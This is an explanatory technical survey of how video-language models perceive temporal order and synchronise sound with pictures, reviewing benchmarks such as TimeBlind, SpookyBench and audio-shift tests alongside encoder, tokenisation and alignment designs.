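*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 600 pairs of short videos. Both videos in a pair show the same people, objects and background. In one pair, for example, a person shakes a cup in one video and holds it still in the other. Each pair comes with two questions, and each question has a different right answer for each video. A model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos, so random guessing would score (1/2)⁴, or about 6.3%. People scored 98.2%, although each person saw only one video with one question at a time.

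The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 48.2% with one frame per second. GPT-5 scored 46.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.6%. Li and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with three of the controls:

| Input to GPT-5 | Single questions right | All four answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal video | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| Shuffled frames | 49.6% | 3.0% |
| One frame | 52.2% | 4.5% |
| No video | 47.3% | 1.5% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 6.3% |

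GPT-5 uses the order of the frames, since shuffling them removed its entire advantage over guessing. The scores below 6.3% are to be expected, because a model that can't tell the two videos apart often gives the same answer for both, and then it can't get all four right.

GPT-5 did best at recognising what happened (58.3%) and worst at describing how it happened (32.4%), for example how fast or how forcefully. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the line between gentle and forceful can be subjective, but people had little trouble with the test as a whole.

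*Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents DyBench, a benchmark of 1,507 video pairs. The model must answer the same question correctly for both videos in a pair. The researchers made some pairs by playing a video backwards, so that a door opens in one version and closes in the other. They made others by mirroring the picture or by joining two events in the opposite order. The results include no human score.

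| Task | Guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that can be reversed | 11.1% | 66.0% | 92.3% |
| Direction of movement | 6.3% | 9.6% | 36.8% |
| Order of two events | 25.0% | 57.0% | 84.3% |
| All pairs | 13.3% | 44.9% | 71.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 71.7% to 7.7% when the frames were shuffled. It scored 92.3% on reversible actions, so it can usually tell opening from closing, though this may require only comparing an early frame with a late one. Direction of movement was much harder, and GPT-5.1 was barely better than guessing.

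These tests make it hard to tell how quickly models are improving. Du and colleagues also ran TimeBlind and measured 27.0% for GPT-5.1, while Li and colleagues had measured 48.3% for the older GPT-5. Both used 32 frames per video. A drop that large probably reflects differences in the test settings as well as the models. Neither study includes Gemini 4 or GPT-6 Astra, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

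### Noticing that something is out of order

A model may answer questions about order correctly but fail to detect when a video's timing makes no sense. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* by altering videos of everyday activities. They made spatial anomalies by inserting objects, shifting colours or adding noise, and temporal anomalies by shuffling frames, mixing in other scenes or cutting out several seconds.

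Gemini 2.5 Pro found 91.3% of the spatial anomalies but only 30.6% of the temporal ones. People found 93% of the spatial anomalies and 97% of the temporal ones. Larger models did better only on the spatial anomalies. From the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to the 72-billion-parameter version, the spatial score rose from 19.3% to 56.2%, while the temporal score stayed just under 3%.

The models described the anomalies in their own words, so there is no chance level, and another language model judged the descriptions. Cuts are common in edited videos, so a model might detect one but leave it out of its description. In a related test, the researchers removed a step from a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct sequence from four options 70% of the time, compared with 82% for people. In free summaries, it correctly left out the removed step only 38% of the time, compared with 78%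 for people. The format of the question therefore affects how well a model appears to follow the video.

*What's the Catch?* (Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, 2026) used a simpler task, called TimeCatch. A model sees four to eight pictures from a scene, such as a dive or colliding objects, and has to say whether two neighbouring pictures have been swapped. Guessing gives 50%. Five open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer mostly scored close to that on four sets of scenes, and the best of their 20 scores was 57.4%. On a smaller sample, people scored between 75.0% and 91.7%, depending on the set.

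As a control, Hradil and Sánchez Villegas replaced one picture with random noise, and the best model detected this in up to 99.6% of cases. Noise is much easier to notice than a swap, so the control shows only that the model used the pictures. When asked where the swap was, Qwen3-VL-8B tended to choose the second position, wherever the swap was. Detection improved in a version with 32 billion parameters, but the researchers did not test any commercial models.

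### Shapes that exist only in motion

In all these tests, individual frames show recognisable objects. SpookyBench, introduced by Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, removes them. Each of its 451 videos shows moving black and white specks, and any single frame looks like random noise. In a video of a word, the specks inside the letters move one way and those outside move the other way. The value of a pixel at time t is

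F_t(x, y) = N₁(x, y + vt) inside the letters

F_t(x, y) = N₂(x, y − vt) outside them

N₁ and N₂ are fixed noise patterns that wrap around at the edges, and v is the speed. People see the word because specks that move together appear to belong together.

Comparing two frames is enough to recover the word. Inside the letters, each pixel equals the one that was v rows further along in the previous frame:

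F_{t+1}(x, y) = F_t(x, y + v)

Outside the letters, this is true only by coincidence, for about half of the pixels if black and white are equally common. A program can check each small area and mark those where all the pixels match.

People identified 98% of the words, objects and scenes. All the models scored 0%, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. Part of the reason could be that models normally receive too few frames. At 1 fps people also scored 0%, because the specks moved too far between frames to follow. People reached 59% at 10 fps and 95% at 20 fps, but the four models that Upadhyay and colleagues tested at different rates still scored 0% at 30 fps. A low frame rate therefore can't be the whole explanation for these four models.

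Training on the task didn't help either. Two open-weight models still scored 0% after up to 30 passes through 400 of the videos. But when the motion was computed with a standard algorithm and the outlines of the moving areas were drawn onto the frames, GPT-4o recognised 83% of the objects and 56% of the words, though only 4% of the moving scenes. The frames therefore contained enough information to recognise many of the shapes, but the models couldn't extract it.

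A model that can run code on the video file could do such a calculation itself, just as it can measure a curve in a chart. Upadhyay and colleagues gave models only the frames, and the newest models they tested date from 2025. Their 0% result therefore doesn't show whether newer models or models with code tools can solve the test.

### Would more frames help?

For ordinary videos, a higher frame rate helps up to a point. These are the TimeBlind scores that Li and colleagues measured at three rates:

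| Model | 1 fps | 5 fps | 10 fps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 46.3% | 51.0% | 49.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 31.2% | 31.7% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 25.8% | 35.0% | 26.5% |

The gains from 1 to 5 fps suggest that some errors at the default rate come from sampling too few frames. At 1 fps, for example, a cup that someone is shaking may appear in nearly the same place in every frame. The drop at 10 fps must have another cause, since the models had more information. They may be worse at picking out the relevant frames from a longer sequence.

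Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, found a similar rise and fall when they gave models more frames of people's faces. They also report that the order of the frames made little difference to accuracy. They attribute part of the problem to sparse sampling, because some facial expressions last only a quarter to half a second. At one frame per second, a sampled frame would catch such an expression 25 to 50% of the time. Shuffling the frames can't reveal much if the expression is missing from them, so this result alone doesn't show that the models can't use order.

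Sampling can't explain the TimeCatch results, because the models received both of the swapped pictures.

### What the encoder does with neighbouring frames

Qwen2.5-VL's encoder merges every two frames using two learned matrices, and the result depends on the order of the frames only if the matrices differ. Sethuraman and colleagues found that the matrices are nearly equal in the 7-billion-parameter model, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. A ball that moves left between the two frames therefore produces almost the same vector as one that moves right.

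The encoder doesn't compare one pair of frames with the next either. The researchers measured no attention between pairs in any of its 32 layers. It essentially passes on a series of blended stills, and the language model has to detect what changed between them.

Researchers tested how well models combine frames by cutting a still picture into quarters. The models saw the quarters either one after another, as a four-frame video, or together in one picture. Each question required information from more than one quarter, for example because a line of text ran across the middle.

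| | Quarters shown in sequence | Quarters shown together |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 48% |

Both versions contain the same information, so the models mostly had trouble combining it across frames. Qwen2.5-VL encodes pairs of frames separately, which is a likely cause. Gemini's encoder isn't public, so its lower score for the sequence could have a different cause. Separate encoding doesn't prevent a model from using order, because the language model can attend to all the frames. GPT-4o's success in putting four clips in order supports this.

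### Does the language model lose the direction of time?

Sethuraman and colleagues showed a model a reversed video of a burning candle, in which the candle grew, and the model still described the candle as melting. They also trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's vectors to tell whether a video was running forwards or backwards, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 73.1% at the encoder, 67.9% at layer 9 of the language model and 51.4% at layer 18. They conclude that the encoder records the direction of time and that the language model later overrides this information with learned patterns of how events usually unfold.

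The encoder result is weaker evidence than it seems. That probe received the vectors of successive frames in order, so it could have detected the direction by comparing them, even if the encoder had processed each frame separately.

The drop inside the language model could also have occurred because the probe read only the last visual token there. When models process still pictures, information often moves from the image tokens to the words of the question in the middle layers. If information about the direction of time moves in the same way, it could disappear from the last visual token and still affect the answer.

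Blocking attention between frames, or copying vectors from a forward run into a backward one, could distinguish between these explanations. Sethuraman and colleagues did neither and describe their attention measurements as correlational. The shuffling experiments are causal, but they show only that the answer depends on the order, not where the model uses it.

### Training models to notice changes in time

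Ordinary training videos run forwards and usually show events in a familiar order, so a model can often predict the right answer without checking the order. Ahn and colleagues tried to correct this by training the smaller LLaVA-OneVision on 120,000 detailed, event-by-event descriptions of videos. The model's score for putting four unrelated clips in order rose from 23.0% to 35.3%, and to 41.7% when it also described the video before answering. Asking for the description without the extra training had almost no effect. With eight clips, the trained model got only 4.3% right.

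Du and colleagues trained models on altered copies of videos. For each question, a text-only model first judged whether the right answer would change if the video ran backwards or were mirrored. "Is the door opening or closing?" depends on the direction of time, for example, while "What colour is the door?" doesn't. The model in training then answered each question eight times for the original video and eight times for an altered copy. Leaving out a term for correct formatting, the rewards were

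original: c + 0.3 × c × B

altered copy: 0.5 × (b + 0.3 × b × C)

For the original, c is 1 if an answer is right and 0 otherwise. For the altered copy, b is 1 if the answer changes when it should or stays the same when it should, and 0 otherwise. C and B are the averages of c and b over the eight answers. Suppose six of the eight answers for the original door video are right and four of the eight for the reversed copy change. Each right answer for the original then gets a reward of 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.15, and each changed answer for the copy gets 0.5 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.75) ≈ 0.61. The extra terms increase the reward when the model is both right about the original and sensitive to the change.

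This is how the training affected Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers:

| Test | Before | Ordinary training | With altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DyBench, reversible actions | 70.8% | 71.8% | 81.5% |
| DyBench, direction of movement | 18.2% | 17.6% | 19.8% |
| DyBench, order of two events | 59.7% | 66.3% | 70.5% |
| TimeBlind | 27.8% | 30.5% | 36.0% |

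The gain in judging the order of two events is informative because training never included rearranged events, although more than half of the gain came from ordinary training. Scores on two general video tests also rose slightly, by 0.7 and 1.0 points, so the model became sensitive to time without losing other abilities.

Du and colleagues kept the vision encoder fixed during training, so the improvement must have come from better use of information the encoder already supplied. That makes training a better explanation than the encoder for at least some of the original errors. The model hardly improved at recognizing the direction of movement, even though the training included mirrored videos. The encoder may leave out too much about motion, or this training may have taught the model too little about it, but the experiment can't show which.

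## How does sound enter the model, and how is it matched to the picture in time?

Most video files contain a soundtrack, but a model that accepts video doesn't always receive the sound. It may get the pictures alone, or the pictures with either a written transcript or tokens computed from the sound. These inputs determine which questions about the sound the model can answer without guessing, and whether it could detect a mismatch between sound and picture.

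### No sound, a transcript, audio tokens or a continuous stream

| Case | What the model receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No sound | Pictures only | GPT-5 or Claude, when a developer extracts the frames and sends them as images |
| Transcript | The spoken words as text | Gemini in agentic mode, when it loads only the transcript |
| Audio tokens | Vectors computed from the sound | Gemini with fixed sampling, or Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with a video file |
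| Continuous streams | Short slices of sound and picture, even while it is responding | Thinking Machines' interaction model |

Whether a model receives a video's sound can depend on how the developer sends the video. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni* lists text, images, audio and video as inputs for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. (Alibaba released this model in September 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026).) The model receives both the pictures and the sound if the developer sends a video file, but only the pictures if the developer sends the same video as a list of images.

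A fluent answer to "What is the crowd shouting?" is weak evidence that the model received the sound, because it could have guessed from the picture. Billing and usage records are better evidence. Alibaba Cloud, for example, charges separately for a video's sound and pictures, and its usage records count audio tokens. In its sample request with a sound recording, 114 of the 171 input tokens are audio tokens.

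According to Google's documentation, Gemini receives 32 audio tokens for each second of video when it uses fixed sampling. In agentic mode, the audio it receives depends on what the model selects, so it can differ between two questions about the same video.

Audio tokens can also leave out where a sound came from. Google's software reduces the soundtrack to a single channel, so the sound alone can't show whether a car passed from left to right. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash does the same by default, but developers can switch on stereo or four-channel sound.

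### One second of sound, from wave to tokens

Many models process sound with a separate audio encoder, although Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small don't use one. Qwen3-Omni's software converts the sound to 16,000 samples per second. It then cuts the wave into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples. A new window starts every 10 milliseconds, so one second of sound gives about 100 windows.

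For each window m, the software measures the strength of the sound in 128 frequency bands. In simplified form, the value for band b is

S(m, b) = log Σₖ M_b(k) |X_m(k)|²

Here X_m(k) is the part of the sound in the window at frequency k, and M_b(k) is the weight of that frequency in the band. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. The result is a spectrogram with about 100 × 128 = 12,800 values per second. *OmniVinci* (2025) reports the same sampling rate, window lengths and number of bands for a model with a different encoder.

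The encoder then shortens the spectrogram. In Qwen3-Omni, the encoder's first layers combine every eight windows into one vector, which gives 12.5 vectors per second. Attention layers then add information from the surrounding sound to each vector, over spans of one to eight seconds, so the vector for an unclear consonant can reflect the rest of the word. The language model receives these vectors as audio tokens.

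Suppose someone claps 0.43 seconds into the recording. The clap affects the windows that start at 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43 seconds, which belong to the token that covers 0.40 to 0.48 seconds. Whether the token's vector records when the clap occurred within those 80 milliseconds depends on what the encoder learned.

| Model | Audio tokens per second | Sound per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fixed sampling | 32 | 31 milliseconds |
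| Gemma 4 12B | 25 | 40 milliseconds |
| HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni | 25 | 40 milliseconds |
| Qwen3-Omni | 12.5 | 80 milliseconds |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 6.25 | 160 milliseconds |

The soundtrack of a video may get fewer tokens than a separate recording. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes an extra compression step for sound inside videos, so the rate in the table doesn't apply to video soundtracks.

A lower token rate lets a model process longer recordings. At 6.25 tokens per second, ten hours of sound take 225,000 tokens, which fits within Qwen3.5-Omni's limit of 256,000. At Qwen3-Omni's rate, the same recording would take 450,000.

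A higher token rate doesn't guarantee more precise timing. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* compares how well models find the boundaries between sections of a song. With a tolerance of half a second, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 72.9 on one set of songs and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.8, although each Gemini token covers about a fifth as much time. With a tolerance of three seconds, the scores were 85.3 and 77.9. Alibaba's researchers ran this comparison themselves, and the task also depends on knowledge of music. But half a second spans many Gemini tokens, so token length can't explain Gemini's errors.

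### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript records the words someone spoke but usually leaves out tone of voice, loudness, pauses, music and other noises. A sarcastic "Great" looks the same in writing as a sincere one. In the earlier example of a cat knocking a glass off a table, nobody speaks, so the transcript would be empty, even though the crash is the best evidence of when the glass broke. If the transcription software gets a name wrong, a model that receives only the transcript can't check it against the sound.

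Meng and colleagues use separate symbols in their notation for video models, A for sound and T for text such as subtitles or speech-recognition output. Qwen3-Omni's design reflects the same difference. The part of the model that speaks receives audio features directly, because a spoken translation based on text alone can't keep the rhythm and character of the original voice.

Transcripts do take fewer tokens than audio. An hour of speech is roughly 11,000 to 15,000 tokens as text, compared with 115,200 as audio in Gemini. Qwen3.5-Omni uses 22,500 audio tokens per hour, only one and a half to two times as many as the transcript.

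Audio tokens may lose some of the information that a transcript drops. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, 90% of the encoder's training data was for speech recognition. This trains the encoder to record differences between words, but does little to make it record the difference between a slammed door and a dropped book, much as training on captions does little to make CLIP record which way a dog faces. The remaining 10% came from other tasks, and later training can add more. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 72.4 on a test of questions about music, which suggests that its audio tokens contain a good deal besides words.

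### Putting sound and picture on one timeline

The language model reads a single sequence, so the software has to merge the audio and video streams and mark which sounds and pictures occur at the same time. Developers use three methods, often together.

The simplest way to match sound to the picture in time is to use shared timestamps. Qwen3.5-Omni adds timestamps to both the frames and the sound, inserting those for sound at random intervals. *OMCAT* (2024) describes an earlier version of this method that places learned time tokens among both the image tokens and the audio tokens.

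Interleaving places sound near the pictures from the same period. Qwen2.5-Omni uses two-second chunks, each with its image tokens before its audio tokens. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026), a study of token compression, points out that this keeps the sequence in chronological order from chunk to chunk.

The third method is TMRoPE, a time-aligned version of the position codes that give each token a number for time, height and width. The time number is

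t = (time in the video) / δ, rounded to a whole number

where δ is 40 milliseconds in Qwen2.5-Omni, 80 in Qwen3-Omni and 160 in Qwen3.5-Omni. A sound and a picture from the same moment get the same t, so the parts of the attention score that depend on time treat them as simultaneous. Qwen3-Omni also uses 24 pairs of numbers in each query and key for time, compared with 16 in the original design.

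Here is the token order for two seconds of video sampled at 2 fps. V is all the image tokens from two merged frames, A is one audio token, and the small number is t. The tokens in the last two rows are in time order.

| Model | Token order |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | V₀ V₂₅ A₀ A₁ … A₄₉ |
| Qwen3-Omni | V₀ A₀ … A₁₂ V₁₃ A₁₃ … A₂₄ |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | "0.0 seconds" V₀ A₀ … A₆ "1.0 seconds" V₆ A₇ … A₁₂ |

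In Qwen2.5-Omni's token sequence, the first sound (A₀) comes after a frame from a full second later in the video. Because the order of tokens within a chunk doesn't match their order in time, the model needs the position codes to match each sound with the right frames. The order also affects what information each token can use. A₀ can use information from both groups of frames, but neither group can use the sound in its own chunk. Text that follows the video can use all the frames and sound.

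Qwen3-Omni no longer uses fixed two-second chunks. It aligns the tokens directly by their time numbers so that it can handle live input of any length.

### Streams in chunks of 200 milliseconds

Even a model with audio tokens normally takes turns. It receives a recording or a spoken question, then answers, and receives nothing new until it has finished or the user interrupts. In May 2026, Thinking Machines presented a research preview of a model that works differently. Its software divides time into chunks of 200 milliseconds. In each one, the model takes in whatever sound, video and text has arrived and generates 200 milliseconds of output:

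input₁, output₁, input₂, output₂, …

All the chunks go into one sequence, so if the user talks over the model, the user's words enter between two pieces of the model's own speech. Silence also takes up chunks, so its length is part of the input. For tasks that need longer reasoning, the model passes the conversation to a second model, which works in the background.

This matters most when something happens without a sound. According to Thinking Machines, commercial real-time systems use only the audio to decide when to respond. If a user asks such a system to count push-ups, it may agree and then stay silent, because no further speech arrives to trigger a response. A model that receives a new chunk every fifth of a second can speak when it detects a push-up.

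The company's own tests show a clearer benefit for speed than for understanding. The model took 0.40 seconds to respond on average, compared with 0.57 seconds for the fastest competitor. In another test, where people perform an action on camera and ask a question about it, the model scored 54.0%, while GPT-Realtime-2 scored about 58% and Qwen3.5-Omni's real-time version scored 59.0%.

The boundary between this case and ordinary audio tokens isn't sharp. Qwen3.5-Omni also processes sound and video in chunks as they arrive, before the user has finished. Unlike Qwen3.5-Omni, Thinking Machines' model keeps receiving input while it speaks.

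### Which timing errors the frames can reveal

If an editing mistake delays a video's soundtrack by two seconds, a dog's bark gets the same time number as a frame in which the dog's mouth is already closed, because the software takes the times from the file. The model has enough information to notice the error, but the time numbers don't make it compare the sound with the picture. Training may rarely reward that comparison, because sound and picture match in most videos.

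An explicit comparison would look more like the score that Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FATE*, use in a model built for this purpose:

S = (1/T) Σᵢ vᵢ · aᵢ

Here vᵢ and aᵢ are the vectors for the picture and the sound at moment i, and T is the number of moments. The researchers trained their model so that S is highest when the two streams are in step. Models that reduce a whole clip to one vector can't detect this well. When the older model ImageBind had to match a two-second clip to one of about 17 soundtracks from the same video, it chose correctly 4.9% of the time, no better than guessing. A multimodal language model has no built-in score like S and would have to learn a similar comparison through attention.

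The frame rate limits how small a timing error any comparison of sound and picture can detect. In the example with the cat, suppose the glass breaks at 3.7 seconds. At 1 fps, it is whole in the frame at 3 seconds and broken in the frame at 4 seconds. If the sound of the crash comes 0.2 seconds late, at 3.9 seconds, it still falls between those two frames, so the delay can't be detected. If it comes two seconds late, at 5.7 seconds, the delay can be detected because the frames at 4 and 5 seconds show broken glass before the crash is heard.

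A shift is visible only if it moves the sound past a frame. For an event at a random moment that leaves a lasting change, the chance of this follows the same rule as the chance of catching a brief event in a frame:

P = min(1, s × f)

where s is the size of the shift in seconds and f is again the frame rate.

| Shift | 1 fps | 2 fps | 5 fps | 25 fps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
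| 0.5 seconds | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 1 or 2 fps, a model could therefore notice a two-second shift from a single clear event, but it would usually have no evidence of a lip-sync error of a tenth of a second. In several minutes of speech, however, some frames will happen to catch closed lips, and a model could check each one against the sound at that instant. So Guan and colleagues' conclusion that Qwen3-Omni's 2 fps rules out fine-grained synchronisation altogether is slightly too strong for long videos.

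Such a check would be very difficult in practice. At Gemini's default resolution, a single image token can cover an area larger than a speaker's mouth. Qwen's encoders merge frames that are half a second apart. The time numbers are also coarse. A delay of a tenth of a second moves a sound by two or three steps in Qwen2.5-Omni, but by less than one in Qwen3.5-Omni, so the sound's time number may not change.

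More frames would help, but at 70 tokens each, 25 frames per second would take 1,750 tokens for every second of video. *OmniEncoder* (2026) proposes a way to process video at 25 fps while passing fewer tokens to the language model. Its encoder receives one audio token and one motion token for each time step, along with the usual detailed image tokens, then cuts the detailed tokens back to 2 fps. The language model gets about as many tokens as it normally would in Qwen2.5-Omni, but with much finer information about when something moved.

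## Do models notice when sound and picture do not match?

If a soundtrack comes two seconds late, the model's input contains evidence of the error even if it includes only one or two video frames per second. Researchers have edited the sound of ordinary videos to test whether models use this evidence. Most of the models rarely reported the mismatch, although specialised networks learned to detect such errors years ago.

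### Networks trained on synchrony itself

SyncNet, which Chung and Zisserman introduced in 2016, compares lip movements with speech. According to *Dynamic Temporal Alignment of Speech to Lips* (2018), SyncNet turns five consecutive frames, or 200 milliseconds of video, into one vector and the same length of sound into another. Training moves the two vectors closer together if they come from the same moment and farther apart if they don't. Nobody has to label the videos, because shifting the sound of a normal video in time produces a mismatched pair.

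To find the delay in a new video, software compares the vectors at many offsets and picks the one with the smallest average distance:

k = argmin_j average_t ‖v_t − a_(t+j)‖

Here v_t is the picture vector at frame t and a_(t+j) is the sound vector j frames later. *LRW-1000* (2018), a lip-reading dataset, used SyncNet this way to correct its videos, searching up to 15 frames in each direction (0.6 seconds at 25 fps). *Synchronising audio and ultrasound by learning cross-modal embeddings* (2019) reports that SyncNet is more than 99% accurate, counting a result as correct if people can't detect any remaining error.

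In 2018, Korbar and colleagues, and separately Owens and Efros, extended this kind of training from lips to sounds in general. Later networks such as Synchformer estimate how far sound and picture are out of sync in many kinds of video.

Multimodal models learn mainly by predicting text, which seldom rewards comparing the sound with the picture.

### Shifting, muting and swapping the sound

Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, used videos of falls, crashes and other accidents, in which the picture creates a strong expectation about the sound. They left the picture x unchanged and edited the soundtrack a in three ways:

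shift: (x, a) → (x, a moved about two seconds earlier or later)

mute: (x, a) → (x, silence)

swap: (x, a) → (x, soundtrack of another video)

In the shift test, they asked directly whether sound and picture were in sync and, if not, which came first and by how much. In the mute test, they only asked the model to describe the audio, and in the swap test to describe what it saw and heard. GPT-5.4 then sorted the replies. These are the percentages of correct replies for unedited and edited clips:

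| Model | In sync: unedited | Shifted | Sound present: unedited | Muted | Sound fits: unedited | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.9 | 46.5 | 100.0 | 13.4 | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 83.8 | 13.7 | 100.0 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 35.9 | 26.8 | 66.2 | 4.2 | 88.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 100.0 | 1.4 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 37.3 |
| Ming-flash-omni 2.0 | 54.2 | 20.1 | 95.7 | 54.9 | 90.1 | 15.5 |
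| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.9 | 9.9 | 99.3 | 2.1 | 89.4 | 15.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 100% to 13.4% when the sound was muted. Five of the six models described sounds that matched the picture for more than 80% of the silent clips. The models very rarely reported silence when there was sound.

Wen and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. The models seem to infer the sound of an accident from the picture, much as they say an ostrich has two legs when the image has been edited to show a different number.

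### Why Qwen3-Omni's perfect score was empty

Qwen3-Omni judged every unedited clip correctly in the synchrony test but only 1.4% of the shifted ones. The right answer for every unedited clip is "in sync", so a model can score 100% on them by always giving that answer. Qwen3-Omni also gave it for 98% of the shifted clips. The test contains three versions of each video (in sync, early and late), so the model's overall accuracy was

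(100 + 2 × 1.4)/3 ≈ 34.3%

A program that ignored the video and always answered "in sync" would score 33.3%.

A fairer measure is how much more often a model reports a problem when there is one:

D = share of shifted clips it calls out of sync − share of unedited clips it calls out of sync

D is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, and close to zero for one that guesses. Qwen3-Omni's D is about 2 percentage points. MiniCPM-o 4.5 labeled about a quarter of the shifted clips and 16% of the unedited ones as out of sync, so its D is about 9 points. MiMo-V2.5 labeled about a quarter of each group as out of sync, so its D is close to zero.

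Gemini 3.1 Pro was more sensitive than these three but scored much lower on unedited clips. It called roughly two thirds of the shifted clips out of sync, including about a fifth for which it got the direction wrong, but it also called 45% of the unedited clips out of sync, so its D is about 20 points. On another set of videos, it did better with larger shifts, as one would expect of a model that compares sound with picture. Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o failed at every size of shift.

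A second benchmark, *AVTrace* (Zhang, Mahendra and colleagues, 2026), found similar results. It tested five open-weight models on 444 synchronised and 556 unsynchronised clips, and they scored between 41.4% and 49.7%. Always answering "out of sync" would score 55.6%, and always answering "in sync" would score 44.4%. Qwen3-Omni's 43.5% is consistent with nearly always answering "in sync", though the score alone can't prove that it did.

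### What the mute and swap tests leave open

Only the shift test includes a question about the mismatch. Asking a model to describe the audio implies that there is some, so it might do better if asked whether the clip was silent. In the swap test, a model could accurately describe both the picture and the wrong soundtrack without mentioning that they don't belong together. GPT-5.4 had instructions to count ambiguous replies as a match. The low swap scores therefore show that models seldom mention a mismatch unprompted, but they don't establish that models can't detect it.

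The mute result is more clearly an error, because describing a thud in a silent clip is wrong whatever the prompt implies. But the test doesn't show whether the model failed to represent the silence or represented it and still described the sound the picture suggested.

Wen and colleagues could send GPT-5.5 only video frames, so they left it out of the table. They still asked it about a clip whose sound came 2.39 seconds late. Its answer was that the impact sound matched the fall and that any offset was probably below 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. This accidental control shows that a model can describe timing confidently and precisely without receiving any sound.

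### Moving a sound to a different event

In *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding*, Jeong, Kim and Ro (2026) used videos with four labelled actions and an added cue sound. They asked models which action took place when the sound played, without using the word "sync". Then they moved the whole soundtrack by 4, 8 or 16 seconds, so that the cue coincided with a different action.

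OmniVinci, an open-weight model, still chose the original action in 34.3 to 38.0% of cases, depending on the size of the shift, and the newly matching action in only 22.7 to 29.4%. The picture can't have suggested the original answer the way a fall suggests a thud, because the cue was a sound added from outside the video. The original action may have been easier to notice, but either way, the model gave little weight to what was happening when the cue sounded.

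Jeong and colleagues then increased that weight without any training. Their method runs the model on four versions of the input and compares the scores for each possible answer. One version is the original. In the others, the software divides the video into 30-second windows and exchanges the two halves of each window, in the sound only (A), in the picture only (V) or in both (AV). The new score is

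z′ = z + (α/2)(z − z_A − z_V + z_AV)

where α sets the strength of the correction. Exchanging both streams changes the order of events but keeps each sound with its picture. Including z_AV therefore helps to separate the effect of matching sound and picture from the effect of order.

Suppose the right answer scores 2.0 on the original, 1.4 and 1.5 when only one stream changes, and 1.9 when both do. The expression in brackets is then 1.0, and with α = 1.5 the score rises to 2.75. A wrong answer that scores 2.3 in all four versions stays at 2.3, so the right answer now scores higher.

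On the unshifted cue-sound questions, the method raised OmniVinci's accuracy from 44.3% to 49.8%. A second model, video-SALMONN 2+, gained 3.0 points. The researchers chose α using the same three benchmarks they report results on, so the gains may be slightly too high. But the method doesn't change the weights, so the models' scores must already depend on some information about which sound goes with which picture.

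### Which scene is on screen while a phrase is spoken?

In *SyncRA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a stricter test from 100 videos with speech. Each video has four spoken phrases, each in its own time window, and the model must say which scene is visible during each phrase. The researchers swapped pairs of windows in the sound, in the picture or in both. Swapping only one stream changes the right answer, but swapping both keeps each phrase with its scene, so the answer stays the same.

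A model gets credit for a phrase only if it answers correctly for the original and all three altered versions. With four options, random guessing would earn credit for about 0.4% of phrases, or (1/4)⁴. A model that always names the original scene would score zero.

| Model | As released | Trained on answers only | Trained with SyncRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 2.25% | 11.00% | 20.75% |
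| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 35.50% | 57.25% | 62.25% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 13.25% | 34.00% | 62.50% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 0.50% | 6.00% | 16.50% |

The released models differ widely. MiniCPM-o 4.5 followed the altered pairings for more than a third of the phrases but missed about three quarters of the timing shifts in Wen and colleagues' test. Linking speech to the current scene and reporting a timing error seem to be partly separate abilities.

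SyncRA adds a second term to the usual training loss:

L = L_answer + 0.1 × L_sync

L_sync has the same form as CLIP's loss, but it matches the sound and the picture of each short interval within one video, rather than pictures and captions. It acts on the vectors at one layer of the language model. All the candidates come from the same video, so recognising the general topic doesn't help find the match.

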